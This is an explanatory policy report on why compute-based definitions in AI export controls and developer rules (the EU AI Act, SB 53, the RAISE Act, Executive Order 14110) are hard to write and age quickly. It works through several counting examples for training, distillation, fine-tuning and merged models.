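# Why precise rules on AI exports and AI training are hard to write and quick to go out of date

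## What the rules restrict and why they need definitions

Governments restrict advanced artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through two kinds of law. Export controls limit the sale of powerful computer chips to certain countries and, since November 2026, the renting of those chips to companies based there. Rules on developers require the companies that build the most capable AI models to report what they are building, test it for dangers, and guard it against theft. Both kinds of law must define which chips or models they cover. Lawmakers have mostly based these definitions on quantities of computing, because engineers can count those. But AI methods keep changing what a given quantity of computing can do, so a threshold that covered the right models in one year may cover the wrong ones a few years later.

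### Training, inference and how to count them

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, in a fixed arrangement. Training sets those numbers. In the first stage, pre-training, a program adjusts the parameters to make the model's predictions more accurate across an enormous body of text or other data. Developers then refine the model by fine-tuning it on narrower data and by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. Inference means running the model to produce output, either for customers or for the developer's own use.

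Both consist of arithmetic. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single step such as adding or multiplying two numbers stored in the computer's version of scientific notation. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare the FLOP in a training run to the distance a car has travelled, and a chip's FLOP per second to the car's speed. Export controls are mostly based on chip speed, while rules on developers are mostly based on the total FLOP used in training.

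*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses Nvidia's A100 chip as an example. The chip's top speed is 312 trillion FLOP per second, so one A100 running at that speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Roughly 10,000 of them would need a year to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in several American rules. In practice it would take somewhat longer, since real machines run below their top speed. A limit on the speed of each chip therefore does not cap the size of a training run, because someone with slower chips can use more of them or run them for longer, and pay more for electricity.

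Two rules of thumb give the totals for an ordinary language model:

- Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- Inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed

A token is a word or a piece of one. The 2 arises because each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition for every token. Training costs three times as much per token because the computer must also work out how far each parameter contributed to the error in the prediction, and that second pass takes about twice the arithmetic of the first. (Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token. For those, only the parameters in use count.)

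GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens. The first formula gives 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP for its training and the second gives 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token for running it, close to the figures of 3 × 10²³ and 3 × 10¹¹ that Pistillo and colleagues cite. Processing one token therefore takes about a trillionth of the compute used for training. But inference compute adds up across users, and by these formulas the total exceeds training compute once a model has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on, or about 900 billion for GPT-3. A service with hundreds of millions of users can process many times that number.

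Training compute became important to lawmakers because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable. A larger model can hold more patterns, a larger dataset contains more patterns to learn, and by the first formula both require more compute. Researchers have found fairly regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between pre-training compute and a model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. Heim and Koessler report that improvements in loss tend to go with improvements in capability, though the two are not the same, and Pistillo and colleagues add that capability sometimes jumps unexpectedly. Developers accordingly used more compute, and the amount behind notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024.

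### Export controls and rules on developers

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022. A year later, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised those controls. It was issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes American export controls. Whether a chip falls under the controls depends largely on its total processing performance (TPP), a measure of speed. The controls have since loosened in places. A BIS rule of 15 January in the Federal Register (2026) sets conditions for licensing exports of some advanced chips to China and Macau. One condition limits a seller's shipments there to half of what it ships to American customers.

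In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

Renting chips stayed outside the controls the longest. BIS concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to the export regulations, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under that interpretation, a company that could not import a chip could still rent the same chip in a third country.

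The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed that opening on 19 November 2026, and rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule at the same time. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that supplies a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China. (The text writes "super intelligence" or "SI" wherever earlier rules wrote "artificial intelligence", following an executive order that changed the term.)

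Rules on developers range from reporting requirements to proposed bans. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to notify the government when they planned a training run above a certain size, describe how they protected the model weights, and share the results of their safety tests. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the largest models to evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The strictest proposals would ban training above a set amount of compute.

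The table gives the main instruments and the quantity on which each one turns.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| US chip export controls (2022, revised 2023) | In force | Speed of a chip, and speed relative to its size |
| US licensing rule for some chips to China and Macau (January 2026) | In force | Speed and memory bandwidth of a chip; share of shipments |
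| US remote-access rule (November 2026) | In force | Combined speed of the chips serving certain foreign companies |
| US control on model weights (January 2025) | Rescinded | Training compute of closed-weight models |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | In force | Training compute, above 10²⁵ FLOP |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked | Training compute, above 10²⁶ operations |
| California SB 53 | In force | Training compute, above 10²⁶ operations; developer's revenue |
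| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Training compute; developer's revenue |
| Bans on large training runs | Proposals only | Training compute |

### Why the law measures a stand-in

In the remote-access rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security lists more effective weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and "weaponized disinformation" among its concerns. An official cannot judge the risk of these harms from a chip's data sheet or a plan for a training run, so the law uses a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for the harm.

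Heim and Koessler make the best case for using training compute as that proxy. It is easy to calculate, and developers can estimate it before training starts. An outside party, such as the company renting out the chips, can check it without learning the developer's secrets. Models that take more compute also cost more to train, so a rule based on compute mostly leaves universities and small firms alone. Tests of what a model can do fit the purpose of the rules better, but they are much harder to carry out well and can't be run before the model exists.

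A rule that uses a proxy makes two kinds of error. Suppose the operator of a fairground ride wants to keep out people whom the safety bar would not hold. Height is a quick way to guess who they are, so the operator turns away anyone shorter than 1.40 metres. This rule is over-inclusive because it covers people outside its purpose, such as a short, stout adult whom the bar would have held. It is also under-inclusive because it misses people it was meant to exclude, such as a tall, thin child who could slip out. Raising or lowering the limit reduces one error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a better proxy.

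Compute thresholds are both too broad and too narrow. Heim and Koessler accept that some models trained with a lot of compute may pose little danger and that some trained with much less may pose a lot. They call compute a "crude proxy" for capability and an even cruder one for large-scale harm.

### Rules and standards

The operator could have put up a different sign: "No one may ride whom the bar cannot safely hold." That wording matches the purpose exactly, but somebody has to judge every person in the queue. Lawyers call the first kind of sign a rule and the second a standard. *Rules versus Standards* (1992), an economic analysis by the Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow, is the usual source on the choice between them. It distinguishes them by when the law gets its content. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before anyone acts, while a court or an official settles much of a standard's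 content when applying it to what somebody has already done.

A rule usually takes more work to write, because someone must do the research and settle the hard cases in advance. A standard takes more work to use, because people must guess how an official will later read it, and the official must then decide. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to act as the law intends when they can easily find out what a rule requires than under a standard whose meaning is settled only after they have acted.

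*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) separates how precise a rule is from whether its content is fixed in advance. A rule's content is fixed in advance whether it consists of one number or pages of fine distinctions. An AI rule can therefore be long and include several measurements and exceptions, as export controls now do, though people often speak as if the only choice were between a bare compute figure and a vague phrase like "dangerous model".

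In practice, rules often mix the two forms. The EU AI Act has a broad category for models that pose "systemic risk" and presumes that any model above a compute threshold belongs to it. The remote-access rule uses a term that sounds like a standard, "significant" computing power, but defines it as more than 12,000,000 units of combined TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The same rule also depends on what the exporter knew about the customer, which can't be determined by a numerical threshold.

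The case for precise rules is strong in AI. A chip exporter needs to know before shipping whether it needs a licence, and a developer needs to know which duties a training run will trigger before spending hundreds of millions of dollars on it. A standard whose meaning courts settle three years later is little help to either. But the work of writing a rule is easiest to justify when lawmakers can do it once and apply the result for years. If the technology changes every few months, they must either keep rewriting the rule or apply one that no longer fits.

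### How a good definition goes wrong

Suppose the fairground fits a new safety bar that holds much smaller riders. Height can be measured as accurately as before, but its connection to safety has changed, so the 1.40-metre limit now excludes many people who could ride safely. A precise legal definition has the same weakness. It relies on the link between proxy and purpose that existed when it was written, and new methods then change that link while the text stays the same.

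With AI, the link can shift either way. Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of capability with less training compute, so models that would once have crossed a fixed threshold start to fall below it. Developers can also get more out of a model by letting it compute for longer on each question, which adds nothing to the training total. But experience may show that models just above the threshold are fairly harmless, and falling prices can bring the threshold within reach of small firms, for whom the duties are a heavy burden. Heim and Koessler conclude that it is not obvious whether a threshold should go up or down over time.

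They expect the drift to be gradual, whereas the researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds may quickly become obsolete. The disagreement matters for how lawmakers should write these laws. A review every year or two is enough if the link weakens slowly, but if a single change of method can break it within months, even a well-run review will tend to come late.

How much an error in a definition matters also depends on what the rule does to the models or chips it covers. Requiring a report on a harmless model takes up some of the developer's staff time and gives the government a report of little use, while banning the model deprives the world of its benefits. Missing a dangerous model is also worse under a ban, because the ban has then failed at its only purpose, whereas a government that doesn't receive a report may still get the warning some other way. Licence requirements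 fall in between, since an official can still grant permission.

Heim and Koessler base their recommendation on this difference. They would use compute as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, and would generally base the developer's obligations on evaluations and risk assessments. They accept that a threshold might trigger precautions immediately, provided that regulators can lift any that prove unnecessary. A ban on training makes that condition hard to meet, because the best evidence that a model was harmless would come from testing it, and the ban prevents it from being built.

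## What counts as training

A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is ambiguous until lawmakers specify which computation counts toward it. Pistillo and colleagues found no agreed standard. Researchers who estimate training compute usually count only the final pre-training run and leave out test runs and any later work on the model. This omission mattered little when the later stages used little compute. Developers now use far more for reinforcement learning and for generating training data with other models, so two lawyers who count differently can disagree about whether the same model crosses the threshold.

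### The wording of each law

Under Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act, a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and therefore to pose systemic risk, when "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*, text as of July 2026). "Cumulative" implies that more than one stage of training counts, but the article doesn't list the stages.

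Under Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, the total computing used for training includes computing for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". Its examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, meaning training data that a model produces. Reinforcement learning is not among the examples but clearly fits the description. Recitals are the explanatory preamble to an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the law's articles, but they create no duties themselves.

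The European Commission gave more detail in July 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. It decided that methods change too fast for a complete list of activities to be feasible, so developers should instead count all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has had the power to fine developers since August 2026.

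Whether computing counts therefore depends on the developer's intention under the recital and on what the computing achieved under the guidelines. The two tests give different results when a training run fails. The developer intended the run to improve the model, so it arguably counts under the recital's wording, but the Commission lets developers leave out computing that helped only because the staff learned something from it.

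California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is almost identical. Both states name reinforcement learning, which the EU recital leaves out, and omit synthetic data, which the recital includes. A prosecutor could argue that the word "include" allows other items to be counted, but "the original training run" is singular, which gives a developer good reason to leave out failed runs and experiments.

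The American texts also cover integer arithmetic, while Article 51 refers only to floating-point operations. Read literally, the EU threshold would not count training done in integers.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had the least detailed wording. DatacenterDynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* quotes it as covering any model "trained using a quantity of computing power greater than" 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. That passage doesn't specify which computing counts toward the total. In 2024 BIS proposed a reporting rule to carry out the order, and Steptoe's *BIS proposes new reporting requirements for advanced AI models and computing clusters* quotes its trigger as "any AI model training run" above 10²⁶ operations. The proposal applied the threshold to a training run instead of a model,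 which matters when a developer trains one model in several stages.

| | EU AI Act with Recital 111 | Commission guidelines | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | Executive Order 14110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unstated |
| Reinforcement learning | Unnamed, but fits the description | Yes, under the general rule | Yes | Unstated |
| Synthetic data | Yes | Yes, unless publicly accessible | Unstated | Unstated |
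| Failed runs and experiments | Arguable | No, if only people learned from them | Unstated; "the original training run" suggests no | Unstated |

### The Commission's exceptions

Of these texts, only the European Commission's guidelines have real rules for counting computing, and some of the rules produce odd results in extreme cases. Suppose a developer has a model write 100 practice problems and trains on the best ten. The developer must count the computing for all 100, since it needed the 100 to find the ten. It would have to count the entire batch even if it kept only one problem in a thousand. But if the experiment fails and the developer discards everything, none of the computing counts.

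Synthetic data that anyone can download is exempt, because a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. That is reasonable for data somebody else posted years ago. But the exemption applies no matter who published the data or why, so a developer could apparently reduce its own total by posting its synthetic data online.

Developers may also leave out safety tests, other diagnostic work, and the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning.

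The guidelines also give "training compute" two meanings, so a single model can have two correct totals. To determine whether a model poses systemic risk, the developer uses the broad cumulative total. For other models, the developer counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", which excludes the generation of synthetic data. The developer compares this narrower total with 10²³ FLOP, the Commission's rough threshold for calling a model general-purpose.

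### A model near the line

Take a model with 1.5 × 10¹¹ active parameters (the ones in use on any one token), trained on 10¹³ tokens. The formula for training compute gives

6 × (1.5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The developer also used 10²⁴ FLOP to write some of the training data with a larger "teacher" model, and later used 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for reinforcement learning. The three total 1.12 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the EU threshold.

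The Act requires a total of more than 10²⁵, and pre-training alone falls short. Adding the synthetic data brings the total to exactly 10²⁵, which is still not enough. Adding reinforcement learning instead brings it to 1.02 × 10²⁵, which is enough. The result therefore depends on whether reinforcement learning counts, and the synthetic data matters only if some of the reinforcement learning is excluded.

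Some of it might. In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts at a task, and the developer then uses the scored attempts to adjust the parameters. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes about 6, so if the developer trains once on every token generated, a quarter of the compute goes into generation. Here that would be 3 × 10²³ FLOP. A developer that counted only the parameter updates, and whose synthetic data was public, would count 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and stay under the threshold. The guidelines' annex has no specific rule for these attempts, but they contributed to the model's capabilities and resemble private synthetic data, so the better reading is that they count toward the cumulative total.

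Every total for this model is far below the American threshold, so the next table adds a model with ten times as many parameters and ten times the other two amounts.

| Law or method | Total for the model above | Covered? | Total for the larger model | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training run only (researchers' convention) | 9 × 10²⁴ | No law uses it expressly | 9 × 10²⁵ | No law uses it expressly |
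| EU AI Act with Recital 111 | 1.12 × 10²⁵ | Yes | 1.12 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Commission guidelines, private synthetic data | 1.12 × 10²⁵ | Yes | 1.12 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Commission guidelines, public synthetic data | 1.02 × 10²⁵ | Yes | 1.02 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | 1.02 × 10²⁵, or 1.12 × 10²⁵ with synthetic data | No | 1.02 × 10²⁶, or 1.12 × 10²⁶ with synthetic data | Yes |
| Executive Order 14110 | 9 × 10²⁴ to 1.12 × 10²⁵ | No | 9 × 10²⁵ to 1.12 × 10²⁶ | Unclear |
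| BIS proposal of 2024, each stage treated as a separate run | 9 × 10²⁴ at most | No | 9 × 10²⁵ at most | No |

California and New York law give a clear answer for the larger model because both statutes name reinforcement learning. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) likewise tells developers that later modifications can push a model over the threshold even if its original training run stayed below it. The executive order used the same threshold but didn't say how to count compute toward it, so the developer would not have known whether the model was covered.

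### A model distilled from another

Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. The student can come close to the teacher's ability with much less training of its own, so its compute total depends heavily on whether the teacher's compute counts. Suppose a firm trains a teacher with 10²⁶ FLOP. A second firm uses 10²³ FLOP to generate examples with that teacher and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a student on them. The student's total is about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP if a rule leaves out the teacher's training, and more than 10²⁶ FLOP if the rule includes it.

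The European Commission has chosen the lower figure for the EU. The developer counts the compute used to run the teacher, unless the resulting data is public, but not the compute used to train the teacher. If the second firm bought the teacher's answers through an online service, though, it probably doesn't know how many parameters the teacher has, and without that number it can't calculate how much compute each answer took.

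The wording of the California and New York laws does not settle whether the computing power used to train a teacher model counts towards a student distilled from it. Distillation normally creates a new model, so it is hard to describe it as a modification of "a preceding foundation model", although that phrase fits better if the developer makes the student by cutting down the teacher's own weights. *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl, 2025) suggests that California may have to count the teacher, because otherwise a developer could train a large model and distil it into a smaller one that falls outside the law. If one company did both, the law would still cover it as a frontier developer because it had trained the teacher. A company that distilled another developer's model would not be covered on that basis.

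New York's original RAISE Act treated a smaller model as a frontier model if its developer had spent at least $5 million distilling it from an existing frontier model, according to Mondaq's *New York enacts RAISE Act for AI transparency amid federal preemption debate*. Cooley reports that the amended law removed this provision, along with a test based on training cost. A court now asked to count the larger model's training compute toward the smaller model's total might well read the deletion as a sign that the legislature had decided against it.

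The abandoned provision had the advantage of measuring what the student's developer had spent. The developer could look this up in its own accounts, and nobody needed to know how the teacher was trained. But spending is a loose measure of how much ability passes from one model to another, and the cost of generating a given amount of data falls as chips improve.

### Changing somebody else's model

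Many companies take a model whose weights are public and train it further for their own purposes. The EU must then decide which company counts as the model's provider and owes the legal duties. The European Commission treats the company making the change as the provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its working test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

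For the model with a total of 1.12 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a third is about 3.7 × 10²⁴. By the usual formula, that is enough for roughly four trillion tokens of additional training, far more than a company would need to adapt the model to customer service. The Commission accepts that few modifications may meet the test today and describes the test as "primarily forward-looking".

If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original model posed systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP otherwise. A company that exceeds the applicable limit with a systemic-risk model takes on the systemic-risk duties for its own version and must notify the Commission.

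California's vetoed SB 1047 would have used a fixed amount, which a California Assembly analysis gives as 3 × 10²⁵ operations of fine-tuning on a covered model. The EU's threshold is one-third of the original model's training compute. The two nearly coincide for an original trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, but for one trained with 10²⁷ the EU's is eleven times higher. The Commission defends a relative test by arguing that training on a given amount of new data takes more compute in a larger model, so a fixed limit would catch smaller changes there. The arithmetic is sound, but the test may not track danger, since a modest change to a very capable model may deserve more attention than a thorough reworking of a weak one. For example, fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals to help with weapons takes very little compute. It would fall well below the one-third threshold, and the Commission would have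 to rely on its broader question about systemic risk.

The test also leaves gaps when several firms are involved. Suppose one firm releases a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another adds 2 × 10²⁴. Under the Commission's rule on reusing existing weights, the result counts as 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the systemic-risk threshold. But the second firm added only 22 per cent of the original compute, so it is not the provider under the one-third test. The first firm isn't responsible for what others do to its model, so nobody clearly owes the duties that apply above the threshold. A chain of firms that each add 30 per cent creates a similar problem, because the guidelines don't settle whether the "original" for the third firm is the first version or the second.

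It can even be unclear who made a change, because some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service without giving them the weights. The Commission would decide case by case, and considers that control of the weights may be an important factor.

California has the opposite problem, because its definition may cover too many companies. Curl reads SB 53 as counting the base model's training compute when somebody fine-tunes it. Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models extensively, might then become a frontier developer by fine-tuning one for customer service. Alibaba did not disclose Qwen's training compute, so neither Airbnb nor the state could be sure whether it had. Yet if the base model's compute did not count, companies could build products on near-frontier models with little oversight. Curl would count that compute but limit the law to companies with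 a substantial business in developing AI.

The statute may already exclude Airbnb. It defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power" as the threshold requires, which most naturally refers to the person's own computing. But the sentence refers back to the definition of a frontier model, which counts the original training run, so a lawyer could argue either side.

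### Merged models

Developers sometimes combine models by averaging their weights. For two models of 1.5 × 10¹¹ parameters, this takes a negligible few hundred billion operations. The European Commission therefore has the developer count the compute used to train the original models as well. Merging two models trained separately with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP each would give a total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

However, averaging usually works only for models that began as copies of the same base. Suppose the base took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a developer made two versions, spending another 3 × 10²³ on each. The merged model's total is 9.6 × 10²⁴ if the base is counted once and 1.86 × 10²⁵ if it is counted for both versions. Counting it once makes more sense, since that work was done only once, but the guidelines do not specify this. Under the American wording, a merger might be a "material modification", though that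 term is written for a single preceding model and this merger has two.

### A model with no final version

Companies often keep changing a model after its release. The European Commission treats everything the developer does to a model after the start of its large pre-training run as part of the same model's life, including work done after release. The developer must therefore keep adding the compute used for updates to the model's total. A model released at 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and updated with 2 × 10²³ FLOP every month would pass the 10²⁵ threshold in the fourth month, with an update no larger than the previous three. The developer would then have at most two weeks to notify the Commission.

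Recital 111 fits the Commission's reading poorly, because it refers to work done "prior to deployment". The reading is defensible, though, because the article itself has no such limit and a model already on the market can plainly receive more training. A developer could still argue before the Court of Justice that the total was fixed on the day of release.

The approach also depends on being able to tell when one model ends and the next begins. A new large pre-training run marks the start of a new model. If a developer instead keeps training the old weights, the result still counts as the same model, and the total can only rise. A modest system could in principle cross the threshold through years of maintenance.

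SB 53 also counts later training toward the total. Separately, *California SB 53* (2025), the copy of the statute in the AGORA database of AI laws, requires a developer to publish a new transparency report when it releases a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. The statute does not define "substantially". Large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial, so the companies bound by this requirement also determine when it applies. New York copied this arrangement.

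### One run in many places

A developer can split a training run among data centres in different cities, but this should make no difference to the total, because none of the thresholds for models depends on location. The European Commission's method for counting from hardware multiplies the number of chips by hours of use, top speed and the share of that speed achieved, and adds up the results wherever the chips are. If several organisations train a model together, the Commission would usually treat the coordinator as the provider. New York's definition of a person includes a "group of persons acting in concert".

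Location mattered for a different duty, the reporting of computing clusters. Executive Order 14110 on AI applied this duty to machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter", so an operator with half its machines on each of two sites could have argued that it had no reportable cluster. The BIS proposal, as Steptoe quotes it, dropped the reference to a single site and relied on the speed of the connections between machines.

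Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay from late 2024, argues that splitting training across sites could undermine compute thresholds more generally. Its best example is a rule that makes data centres check the identity of any customer using enough compute to train a large model. A customer could divide the run among a few facilities and stay below the limit at each one. According to the essay, training across sites is technically hard, and nobody knew whether it would work across data centres with different owners. The problem is one of detection, because splitting a run doesn't change its legal total. The developer still knows that total, but no single data centre operator can see it.

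### Broad totals and honest measurement

The case for counting more than pre-training is that models also gain capability from reinforcement learning and good synthetic data. If only pre-training counted, a developer could move work into later stages and build an equally capable model with a lower counted total. Ordinary improvements in method would have the same effect, even if the developer was not trying to evade the law.

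The objection to a broad total is that it is hard to measure and even harder for an outsider to check. Even a count of pre-training alone is somewhat imprecise. Suppose the developer in the earlier example works from hardware records, using Nvidia H100 chips with a top speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second. At 40 per cent of top speed, 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 6.3 million chip-hours. If the developer instead assumed 45 per cent, the same hours would give 1.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the threshold before any later stage is counted. The European Commission faced the same uncertainty when it estimated the compute behind two existing models from their published chip-hours, and it assumed 50 per cent.

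Memory-saving methods cause another discrepancy. A training program can free up memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. If it recalculates everything, the chips perform about 8 operations per parameter per token instead of the formula's 6, which brings the total in the example to 1.2 × 10²⁵. The Commission lets developers exclude the repeated work, but a developer that reads its total directly from its machines has to know to subtract it.

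The guidelines allow a developer to report an estimate if, in its best judgement, the error is no more than 30 per cent of the reported figure. A developer whose true total was 1.12 × 10²⁵ could in good faith report 8.7 × 10²⁴ and would not have to notify. In the example, synthetic data and reinforcement learning together make up about 20 per cent of the total, so the permitted error is larger than the amount of compute in dispute. Precise rules on what to include will settle few cases this close to the threshold. They matter more for a model whose later training stages use about as much compute as its pre-training.

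Broad counting also weakens outside checks. Pre-training is usually a long job on a large block of chips, which the data centre's owner can hardly miss. Generating synthetic data is inference, so from outside it may look just like serving customers. Sometimes the same computing does both, since a company might answer customers' questions all year and then train its next model on a selection of the answers. Read literally, the Commission's rule on discarded samples would also count the compute used to generate the unused answers. For a model with 1.5 × 10¹¹ active parameters, generating 10¹³ tokens of these answers takes 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But the company would have used that compute to serve its customers anyway, and the guidelines have no rule for computing with two purposes.

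A developer can log its own reinforcement learning about as well as its pre-training, because it schedules and pays for that work. It has no comparable records for another company's teacher or base model. Broad counting is therefore easiest to justify for computing that the developer carried out or paid for. The Commission's decision to leave out a teacher's training is sensible for that reason, even though it lets some capable student models through.

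The California Department of Technology must weigh the same considerations before 1 January 2027, its deadline for recommending whether the legislature should change the definition of a frontier model. By law, it must aim for a simple definition that covers models at the frontier, that developers can apply before training begins, and that outsiders can verify. Counting the compute behind synthetic data or a teacher model would help the definition cover frontier models but make each of the other aims harder to meet. Developers rarely know before pre-training how much reinforcement learning a model will receive.

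## What counts as a large system

Once lawmakers have decided which computing to count, they need a threshold above which a model counts as large. The two most widely used thresholds are 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union and 10²⁶ FLOP in the United States. Both date from 2023, the year OpenAI released GPT-4.

### Where the numbers came from

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Its *Data on AI Models* lists no earlier model at that scale. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the European Commission's research centre, says the EU probably chose a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to cover models as capable as the most advanced ones of the day. The Commission likewise wants the threshold to "single out the most advanced models".

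The American threshold was higher than any publicly known training run when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, as the first model known to exceed it. President Trump had revoked the order a month earlier, so no publicly known model passed the threshold while the order was in force, though companies may have had to report runs they were planning.

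Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting chips for a training run cost about $70 million at 10²⁶ FLOP and about $7 million at 10²⁵, not counting staff and experiments. California's vetoed SB 1047 aimed at projects of a similar size with a training-cost threshold of $100 million, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

In the EU, systemic-risk duties apply when a model's training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. In California and New York, a company becomes a frontier developer when it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, although the main duties there also depend on the company's revenue.

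### What the EU number presumes

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer may rebut this presumption by submitting, with its required notification to the Commission, "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model remains classified as a model with systemic risk.

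The threshold therefore determines who has to produce the evidence. The developer of a model above it must show that the model is an exception, while the Commission must show that a model below it belongs with the most capable ones. The Commission can open such a case itself or after an alert from its scientific panel. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could use this power on ESM3, a model of proteins trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. Biden's order would probably have covered ESM3 automatically, because it set a lower threshold for biological models.

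The case for using training compute to define a large system rests on four premises: compute predicts capability, capability predicts risk, developers can measure compute before release, and a high threshold affects few developers. Heim and Koessler defended all four in 2024. Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, published the same year, makes the best-known objections. The debate is now partly out of date because pre-training then used nearly all the compute. Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning used about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, and the only case they knew of above 14 per cent was a small robotics model.

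### Compute predicts capability

Heim and Koessler argue that developers can't easily get around a compute threshold, because with a given training method, less compute produces a weaker model. A developer might, however, be able to lower a model's score on a particular test without making it much less useful. They admit that performance doesn't rise evenly with compute. On some tasks larger models did worse than smaller ones, although on a few of those tasks even larger models did better again.

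Hooker thought that people who set thresholds overestimate how well anyone can predict which skills appear at which scale. She also pointed out that small recent models often outperform much larger, older ones.

Later evidence partly supports each side. When a company keeps its training compute secret, Epoch AI estimates it from the model's test scores. When Epoch tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is fairly close, since training compute varies by many factors of ten between models. But Epoch had to leave out models less efficient than the Llama 3 family, because older methods got less out of the same compute. Even then, DeepSeek-V2 scored like a model trained with 4.6 times its actual compute. Epoch doesn't use the method for reasoning models, because they gain ability by computing for longer when they answer.

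So compute is a reasonable guide to capability among ordinary models of one generation and a poor one across generations. Erben and colleagues, who support compute thresholds, accept that the link between pre-training and capability has weakened. Size alone has also disappointed on occasion. By Epoch's estimate, GPT-4.5 took three times as much compute as GPT-4, but its release in February 2025 was a widely acknowledged let-down, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

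### Capability predicts risk

Heim and Koessler connect capability with risk because a more capable model can help with more dangerous projects, and because people rely on it for more important work, so its failures do more damage. They also list risk factors that measuring the model can't reveal: whether it helps attackers more than defenders, how many people want to misuse it, and how well society copes with attacks and accidents.

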